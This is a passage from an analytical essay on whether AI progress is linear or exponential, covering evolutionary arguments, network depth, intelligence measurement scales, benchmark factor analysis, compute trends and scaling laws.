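Differences between living people are a bigger problem for Kurzweil's argument. In each of the three human studies, counts varied by 100 per cent or more, and in one they ran from 10 to 25 billion. Some of that may be counting error, but it means two ordinary adults can differ in cortical neurons by about as much as the average human and the average chimpanzee, and there is no evidence that one has twice as many conceptual levels. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that adults have filled up their neocortex and must keep forgetting things to make room. If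 so, people with twice the room should have an enormous advantage. More tissue may be necessary for extra levels, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

### The argument from human evolution

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same history to draw a lesson that directly threatens premise 2. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues against the view that AI can never improve itself explosively because each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more computing power. If that were a general law, he argues, it should have applied to our ancestors too. Yet human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so the jump from ape to human did not require a brain a hundred times as large.

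Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence is that hominid brains grew, even though the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with less brain tissue. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that better "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists know of a similar effect in lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total.

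Better algorithms might also have become harder to find, but Yudkowsky replies that evolution shows no sign of slowing down. By his dates, *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took 1.8 million to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. He supports this with a standard result from population genetics. In a population of size N, a single mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. If N is 10,000, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 1,840 generations. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to about 18,400 generations. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the last, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

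This argument works well against a large multiple, but much less well against premise 2 itself. Suppose humans are one level above chimpanzees and have twice as many neurons, so the multiple is 2. If resources double every sixteen months, a new level arrives every sixteen months. If humans are instead five levels above chimpanzees, the multiple is only about 1.15 and a new level arrives about every three months. Progress is much faster in the second case, but it is linear in both. The step from ape to human gives us only one ratio, so we can't tell whether the next step requires the same multiple, the same added amount or something else.

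Two steps would be more informative than one. The chimpanzee cortex has 5 to 7 billion more neurons than the cortex of a macaque or baboon, or between three and eight times as many. The human cortex has 8 billion more than the chimpanzee cortex, or twice as many. Nobody has a scale for judging whether these are equal steps in intelligence. If they are, it would look more like each step adds a similar number of neurons than like each step multiplies the number by a similar factor.

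Hardware is also hard to separate from algorithms. Yudkowsky himself thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic, since an increase in size alone would have evolved sooner. Size does seem easy to change. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that one stage of cell division lasts nearly five hours longer in human brain progenitor cells than in those of chimpanzees, and suggests that small changes in gene regulation may account for much of our larger brain. But if the algorithms improved a lot, effective compute may have grown far more than fourfold. The evolutionary evidence would then show that good algorithms can make up for a lack of hardware, but not how much compute a level requires when the algorithms stay fixed.

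#### Culture and changing goals

A common reply is that much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies outside the individual brain. Humans can build nuclear weapons because millions of people have passed on what they learned through speech and writing. If crossing the threshold to cumulative culture was a one-time gain, better brains won't bring another gain like it.

Yudkowsky considers arguments for and against this reply. He argues that individual intelligence matters too, since chimpanzees who could transmit skills perfectly would probably still never learn linear algebra. Humans may also have only just crossed the threshold, because we can't copy whole skills from one head to another as AI systems might. On the other hand, going from no transmission of knowledge to a little could be worth far more than going from a little to a lot. But he points out that the printing press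 seems to have brought bigger returns than speech or writing did, which is odd if the main gain was already in the past. He is willing to believe in one-time thresholds but very sceptical that all the big ones are behind us.

I think the cultural reply seriously weakens any attempt to infer from human history how much intelligence additional neurons provide, but it doesn't support premise 2. If culture explains most of our success, the gain in individual intelligence was smaller than it appears, and we know even less about how many neurons that gain required.

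Another reply is that humans look like a sudden leap because we judge them by abilities, such as doing science, that evolution had never selected for directly. The research group AI Impacts makes this argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which examines whether AI is likely to advance in a sudden jump. Natural selection favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and it is far from clear that early humans were disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids. If evolution had selected for humanlike abilities from the start, an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have had them in a somewhat weaker form.

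Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably focused more on intelligence over time. In his view, the cognitive gap could therefore be huge because much more selection went into it, even if returns were not rising. This concession is sensible, but it makes the fossil dates less useful. If the pressure on intelligence rose greatly, equal stretches of time no longer represent equal amounts of selection, and the extra pressure could have masked some diminishing returns.

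### Why depth can be cheap

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common function outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer takes these outputs as its input. A network's *depth* is its number of layers. A layer is a step of calculation, so it need not correspond to a conceptual level.

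The computer scientist Matus Telgarsky proved that depth can save an exponential amount of hardware. His main building block is a function shaped like a tent. As x goes from 0 to 1, the tent rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0. Two units can calculate it:

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

When the output feeds into a second copy, the second tent goes through a full rise and fall while the first rises, and another while the first falls. Two copies therefore produce two peaks, made of four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies produce 2ᵏ.

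In a network with one layer of such units, each unit can supply only one bend. Matching ten stacked tents exactly therefore takes at least 1,023 units, whereas the deep network needs 20. For twenty tents, the figures are 1,048,575 and 40. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), Telgarsky shows that a large gap can remain even when the shallower network only has to approximate the deeper one. For any k, there are networks with on the order of k³ layers that a network with on the order of k layers can't approximate closely unless the shallower network has at least on the order of 2ᵏ units.

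This is a counterexample to premise 2 as a general law. Each new layer reuses everything below it and requires two more units, however many layers there are already. If the supply of units doubled every year, so would the possible number of layers. But Telgarsky chose his function to make depth useful. His theorem is about what a network can represent, and it doesn't show whether training would find the right weights or whether real problems have this structure.

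### Whether deeper models form more levels

Neural networks form some patterns out of other patterns. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) found that an image-recognition network had a unit for cars that combined units for windows, car bodies and wheels. It is harder to tell whether adding layers to an already deep model adds more of these levels.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, using open language models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Every layer in these models reads a running list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, and adds to it. The researchers measured the size of these additions and found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less than layers in the first half. They also skipped layers one at a time, and found that skipping one in the second half affected later calculations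 and the model's predictions much less than skipping one in the first half.

Next they gave the models problems that need several steps, where each step uses the result of the one before. If depth were adding levels, the models should use later layers for harder problems. They found no evidence of this. Finally, they trained simple linear maps to predict the internal state of a deep model from that of a shallower one. Layers at the same *relative* depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar calculations over more layers. If the extra layers had added new levels on top of the old ones, the deeper model's early layers should have matched the whole of the shallower model.

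Deeper models still perform better, with diminishing returns, but they show no sign of a taller hierarchy. This counts against premise 1 for current language models, but it doesn't rule out a network that uses depth better. Language models can also combine results by writing out their reasoning. They run through all their layers again for every word and can build on what they have already written.

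The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* looked like a more direct success for hierarchy. Researchers at Sapient Intelligence released it in 2025, citing the brain as their inspiration. It has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation, and it refines its answer over repeated rounds. With only 27 million parameters, it scored a reported 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

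The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32 per cent on puzzles its developers had not seen, which is impressive for its size. The researchers then replaced the two-level design with an ordinary network of the same size, which came within about 5 percentage points of the original's score without any special tuning. The repeated rounds of refinement mattered far more, as a single round raised the score by 13 points over none. The researchers also trained the model using only the example pairs from the puzzles it would face. It still scored 31 per cent, against 41 with the full training set, so most of its performance did not depend on concepts learned from other puzzles.

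One model on one benchmark can't settle whether hierarchy helps, but nearly all the benefit here came from going over the answer again, even though the designers had built in two levels. Another round takes about as much computation as the last one, which also fits premise 2 poorly.

### How the premises fare

Premise 1 is partly right. Brains and artificial networks both build complex patterns out of simpler ones, and it's hard to imagine a capable mind that didn't. But systems can also become more capable by repeating a calculation or refining what existing layers do, and humans have become more capable by sharing what they know. There is also no agreed way to count levels in a brain, so the claim that intelligence rises with their number is hard to test.

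Premise 2 has weaker support. No study here measures the multiple that a new conceptual level requires, Telgarsky's networks need the same additional resources for each new layer, and human evolution makes a very large multiple implausible. A small multiple remains possible, and so does a large one for some kinds of learning, where the number of combinations to learn grows at every level. A better defense of linear progress would leave out levels and measure how capability changes with compute, which requires a scale for capability.

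## What scale can intelligence be measured on?

A chart of capability against compute needs numbers on both axes. Compute is a count of operations, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses twice as much as one of 10²⁵. Tests of intelligence also produce numbers, but a score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 40. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on what the test scores mean.

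### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens distinguished four types of scale, as CUNY's *Levels of Measurement* recounts. A *nominal* scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts. An *ordinal* scale puts things in order. Minerals, for example, are ranked from 1 to 10 by hardness, with harder ones scratching softer ones, but the steps aren't equal. An *interval* scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10; in Fahrenheit, those two temperatures are 68 and 50. A *ratio* scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be twice another.

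Suppose four AI systems, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on an ordinal scale, which records only their order. Relabelling the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 keeps that order, so the scores can't show whether growth is linear or exponential. If the original scores were on an interval scale, the three equal gaps would stay equal in any unit, and progress would be linear. With different scores, an interval scale could also show that each year's gain was double the last. But the claim that "intelligence doubled" requires a ratio scale, because the zero on an interval scale is arbitrary, and moving it can turn scores of 1 and 2 into 101 and 102.

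A ratio scale must also measure the right thing. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) separates two steps, one from a test result to what the test measures and one from there to what people care about. Both work for sprinting, since someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast. Reaction time also has a true zero, and people with quicker reactions tend to be slightly more intelligent, but nobody thinks halving your reaction time doubles your intelligence.

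Statisticians disagree about how strictly to apply Stevens's types. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them to guide the design of statistical software. Lewis accepts that averages and regressions usually give sensible answers even when the steps of a scale are unequal. Unequal steps matter more for claims about the shape of a growth curve, because stretching part of the axis can change the shape.

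### Why an IQ of 140 is not twice 70

In a classical intelligence test, the testers add up each person's correct answers and rank the totals against a reference population. They then convert each rank to a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than 97.7 per cent of the population is two standard deviations above average and gets an IQ of 130.

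The average IQ of 100 is a convention. If testers had chosen an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an IQ of 140 would be 2.67 and an IQ of 70 would be −2, and dividing one by the other would make no sense. It is also doubtful that equal differences in IQ represent equal differences in intelligence. Going from 85 to 100 takes a person from about the 16th percentile to the 50th, while going from 130 to 145 takes them from the 97.7th to the 99.9th. Both gaps are 15 points because testers imposed a bell curve on the scores, not because anyone found equal amounts of intelligence in them. A table of Stevens's scale types, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark.

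Scores built from ranks are especially bad at tracking growth. If everyone became much better at reasoning but kept the same rank, a newly standardised test would still put the average at 100. Education researchers try to get round this by joining tests for different ages into one scale. Lewis points out that, depending on the method, the same children's progress can appear to speed up or level off as they go through school.

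### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Chess has a better scale, because its ratings predict results. If players A and B have Elo ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect a half each. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 raises it to 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 800 gives 100 to 1.

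This formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the rating is an interval scale. We can convert it into a ratio scale by defining a player's strength as 10^(R/400). The odds between two players are then the ratio of their strengths, and a player with zero strength would always lose. Doubling a player's strength takes about 120 rating points.

The best human chess players are rated around 2,800. By Kurzweil's account, programs passed that level in 1997 with IBM's Deep Blue, and their ratings have kept rising in a nearly straight line. He replies to critics that the logarithmic rating hides exponential progress, and he is right about the odds of winning. A program that gained 40 points a year would multiply its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade.

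In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from similar data. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of computer chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In all five fields, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

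In chess, both readings describe the same progress. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. Strength rises by a factor of about 1.41 per doubling, so it grows as the square root of computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, the rating rises by 30 points a year and strength doubles every four years. The rating therefore grows linearly over time, while strength grows exponentially but more slowly than computing power. Strength would grow as fast as computing power only if each doubling added 120 points.

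For his reply to work, Kurzweil still needs a reason to treat the odds of beating a fixed opponent as the measure of ability. Those odds depend partly on the rules of the contest. Leaving draws aside, a player who is a 10-to-1 favourite in a single game is a 42-to-1 favourite in a best-of-three match. If the single-game odds rise to 100 to 1, the best-of-three odds rise to about 3,400 to 1. Growth is exponential in both formats, but about twice as fast in the longer one, even though the players' skill is the same in both.

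In Lewis's hiring example, Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will almost always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50 per cent will choose her only slightly more than half the time. Alice's odds of "winning" the job vary enormously with the employer, even though her productivity stays the same.

Even in chess, a program's dominance can exaggerate its ability. The best programs almost never lose to people, so their odds of winning are too large to measure, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Lewis suggests that they win so reliably more because they never make clear mistakes than because they play brilliant moves. They also draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers give one side an advantage, so it is debatable whether the results still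 measure skill at ordinary chess.

Being good at a game arguably just means winning, but most work isn't a contest. A programmer with a thousand times the odds of winning a coding competition doesn't necessarily get a thousand times as much done. Thorstad makes a similar point about hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to it, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He asks anyone who makes such a claim to say what they mean by "intelligence" and why that much of it would bring the powers they predict. Chess odds provide a definition, but we can't infer powers outside chess from them.

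### Three definitions and the growth they allow

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's results over all computable environments:

Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ can't exceed 1. This scale has a true zero, but an agent that scores 0.6 can never double its score. Under this definition, intelligence can't grow exponentially forever, however much hardware becomes available. The definition is hard to apply because there is no general way to calculate K, and K depends on the programming language.

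François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 50, it makes sense to call the second twice as efficient. A series of systems that needed half as many rounds each year would be growing exponentially on this measure, at least until they needed only one. But a model that improves because its developers trained it on ten times as much data may not have become more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

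Other writers distinguish an individual's cognitive ability from the power to achieve goals with the help of tools and other people. This collective power has grown enormously over the past 20,000 years, while individual brains have changed little. Economic output is a rough measure of it, which has a true zero and has long grown roughly exponentially. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean this power can therefore defend the exponential view, but the claim is then about a civilisation and its equipment, and it would have been true before computers existed.

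Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already know why they care about money or jobs. The price customers will pay for a better model measures how much they value the improvement, but not how large it is. Altman's forecast relies on this distinction between value and size.

### Item response theory and the ceiling at 100 per cent

Benchmark scores are percentages, which don't show how many times more capable one system is than another. If two pupils get 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test, the first has 1.5 times the second's score but 2.25 times the odds of answering a question correctly, because their odds are 6 to 4 and 4 to 6. Neither ratio measures how many times better the first pupil is at maths.

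*Item response theory* is a method for turning such results into a single ability score. In its simplest form, it treats every question as an opponent with a rating of its own:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. This is the Elo formula with different units. The natural logarithm of the odds of success is θ − b, so each extra unit of ability multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7. A computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit a large table of passes and failures.

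The next table shows how ability, odds and scores are related on a benchmark whose questions are all equally difficult.

| Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

A model that gained one unit of ability a year would move down one row each year. Its ability would grow linearly and its odds exponentially, while its percentage score would follow an S-curve. The score would rise 23 points in the year ability goes from 0 to 1, and about 1 point in the last year. Percentage scores have to flatten near 100 even if progress never slows.

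Scores on real benchmarks often level off earlier because their answer keys contain errors. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted curves to the best scores on five benchmarks up to 2025. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an S-curve with a ceiling of 92 per cent fitted much better than a straight line. For the programming test HumanEval, the estimated ceiling was 104 per cent, which is impossible. The ceilings are rough estimates because each curve was fitted to only seven to ten data points. They also depend on the tests at least as much as on the models.

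Epoch AI uses a version of item response theory to combine many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The method gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability takes models from low scores to high ones, so the benchmark soon stops being useful for comparing them. The index can cover a longer period than any single test because new benchmarks are added as models reach the ceilings of older ones.

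The resulting scale has no true zero and no fixed unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI originally gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed its convention and gave it 150.

The equal steps are also less secure because they depend on the shape of the curve that links ability to scores. On the logistic curve used here, going from 88 to 95 per cent is as big a gain as going from 50 to 73. On a straight line, it's only as big as going from 50 to 57. Epoch AI's researchers compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, and according to Lewis the two fitted almost equally well, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variation. If we assume only that better models get higher scores, we can rank the models but can't measure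 how far apart they are.

### Do AI benchmarks measure one general ability?

A single scale for intelligence makes sense only if scores on different tests largely agree. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. One way to look for such a factor is *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

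AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean two benchmarks rank the models identically. Krakauer found that one component explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests and found that the first component explained about half.

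The samples behind these figures aren't comparable, so the figures don't show that AI is more unified than human intelligence. The models in Krakauer's sample range from the weaker systems of 2023 to much stronger ones released later. A study of children aged five to eighteen would also find that reading, arithmetic and long jump are correlated, mostly because older children are better at all three. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

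Model size may have the same effect as age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied results from a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor largely stood in for model size. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the data better. If Kearns is right, plotting the general factor against compute is partly circular, because the supposed measure of intelligence already reflects model size, one of the main things that compute is used to increase.

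There is also evidence of more specific abilities. After removing the general component, Krakauer found that models with unusually good GPQA scores also tended to do well on competition maths, but relatively badly on school arithmetic and short programming problems. The grouping of science with maths is more informative than the negative relations, which are weak evidence of real trade-offs. Removing a shared component makes the remaining scores negatively correlated on average. With five benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even without trade-offs, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

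Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant, but it was interpretable. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and maths, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. There may be one underlying ability that makes a model better at everything when it improves, or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

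Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are either. The analysis in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports one general factor, with some correlations between particular tests that it doesn't explain, while an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to unmet preconditions, including the need for a set of tests broad enough to cover nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for humans, and AI may need a different one.

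Krakauer suspects that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent in the year to March 2024 to 64 per cent among models released from September 2024 on. The later group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

Even a very strong general factor would show only that models can be ranked in a single order. Krakauer converts his factor into a scale from 0 to 100, on which GPT-4 scores 58. Zero is the score of the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, so including a weaker model would raise GPT-4's score even though GPT-4 itself had not changed.

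### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some statements about progress remain true on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. If one model beats another on a test, it does so whether we express the scores as percentages, odds or log-odds, although a different test may reverse the order. The date when a system first solves a task also doesn't depend on the scale, provided that the standard for solving it stays fixed. We can measure the years between two such dates, but not how much intelligence separates the two tasks.

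Comparisons of the input needed for a fixed result, such as algorithmic efficiency, also remain valid. But as Lewis notes, a method that is ten times as efficient wouldn't necessarily produce a model ten times as capable from the same compute. He also thinks we can sometimes judge that one gap is larger than another when the difference is obvious. For example, we can see that the gap in how democratic countries are is larger between the United States and North Korea than between the United States and Iceland.

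A scale that only ranks systems by intelligence can't support claims that intelligence has doubled, that AI is halfway to human ability, or that progress is linear or slowing down. It also can't support the hierarchy argument's assumption that every conceptual level adds the same amount of intelligence.

Quantities with their own units, such as chess odds, revenue or the length of the tasks a model can complete, can still grow exponentially. To treat growth in one of these as growth in intelligence, one has to argue that intelligence is proportional to it. That argument fails for chess odds because playing a best-of-three match instead of a single game raises the stronger player's odds of winning without making either player more intelligent.

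## How much capability does more compute buy?

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but researchers can measure how using more compute affects how well a model predicts text, how it scores on tests, how long a task it can finish and what each answer costs. These measures change at very different rates as compute increases. Much of the disagreement over whether AI "scales well" comes from people looking at different measures.

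### Growth in compute and spending

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The 90 per cent interval for the yearly growth is four- to sixfold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Most of the growth in compute comes from spending more money. The cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys rises about 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these factors give 5.2, close to the growth in compute. Cheaper computing, the trend that Kurzweil's law describes, therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the doublings. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest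 work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from the capability scale that Epoch AI later turned into its index, and assume that a model's position on it follows a simple equation:

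capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in how much compute went into them, so the slope within a family isolates the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168. The researchers also calculated b for the best models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so on this estimate efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

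The answer depends heavily on the model family. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold improvement and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Any progress that compute doesn't explain must come from better methods, so a small error in k makes a large difference.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate. For each level of capability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a sixteenfold reduction per year, and a weighted average is about sixtyfold. The paper forecasts a reduction of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

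The word "catch-up" in that title matters because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called *distillation*, and reach nearly the same level with a fraction of the compute. That helps followers, but it doesn't help anyone surpass the large model. The method of estimating progress can also produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extending that pace over a year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency.

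After reviewing these studies, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better training data, which makes "algorithmic" something of a misnomer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could speed itself up, and finds that the yearly gain contributes more uncertainty to the result than any other input.

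### What the scaling laws say

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, over many orders of magnitude, the loss of their language models followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, a reduction of 3.4 per cent. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, or about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

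Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a different formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow. Hoffmann's group used the formula to find the best balance between model size and training data. They concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text they used, and demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text.

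E is a floor on the loss. Even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word, because people can continue most sentences in several ways. The rest of the loss is *reducible*. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss, in a formula without a floor, and halving the loss under that formula would take a million times as much compute. The values that Hoffmann's group published imply an exponent of roughly 0.15 for the reducible part, so halving that part takes about a hundred times as much compute. The total falls by much less than half. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, halving the reducible part brings the total down to 1.85.

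### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these returns are poor. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so higher is better. With Kaplan's exponent, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow that steeply. Ord also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before. In most other fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

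Ord doesn't conclude that the companies made a mistake. When they discovered the scaling laws, they were spending so little that they could afford to spend thousands of times more, and the potential benefits were enormous. He thinks progress has been impressive over time but not relative to the resources used, and that financial returns may rise much faster than technical measures of quality.

Even under this unfavourable law, progress is exponential rather than linear. If compute grows fivefold a year, accuracy in Ord's example rises each year by a factor of 5^0.05, or about 8.4 per cent, and doubles in nearly nine years. His other example fits the linear view better. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show scores on AIME, a contest for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rising in a fairly straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in score required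 multiplying compute by roughly the same factor.

The choice of scale matters here as well. Loss is a logarithmic measure. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each word that actually came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20. Someone could therefore say that the same millionfold increase in compute halved the loss or that it made the right word twenty times as likely, and neither figure measures how much more intelligent the model is.

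Ord's claim about better methods is more questionable. He argues that they cut the compute needed by some factor each year but don't change the steepness of the curve. Experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI describes, suggest otherwise. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same loss, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. The advantage grew with scale, so the transformer improved the slope as well as reducing the compute needed. Extending the lines to 10²³ FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, though that is far beyond the range of the experiments. Most of the gain in their analysis came from two changes, the move to transformers and the rebalancing of model size and data that Hoffmann's group proposed. Ord's claim may therefore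 hold for the many small improvements but not for the few big ones.

### The cost of reasoning for longer

Developers of reasoning models can also use extra compute to do more reinforcement learning or to let the finished model write out more reasoning before it answers. Running a trained model is called *inference*. Longer reasoning adds to the compute needed for every answer, whereas training happens once, however many people use the model.

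Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses OpenAI's published charts to compare increasing reinforcement learning with letting models reason for longer. On AIME, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. Ord estimates that a hundredfold increase in inference typically produces the same gain, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning achieves about half as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning length. Companies could increase reinforcement learning by such large factors only because they had started with very little. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, after which most further gains from reinforcement learning will require models to reason for longer, which costs more per use.

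Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. The first objection is fair, because Ord had to read his figures off a few charts from one company, and any model's score has to flatten as it approaches 100 per cent. His ratio is a reasonable rule of thumb for those models, but the evidence is too limited to treat it as a law.

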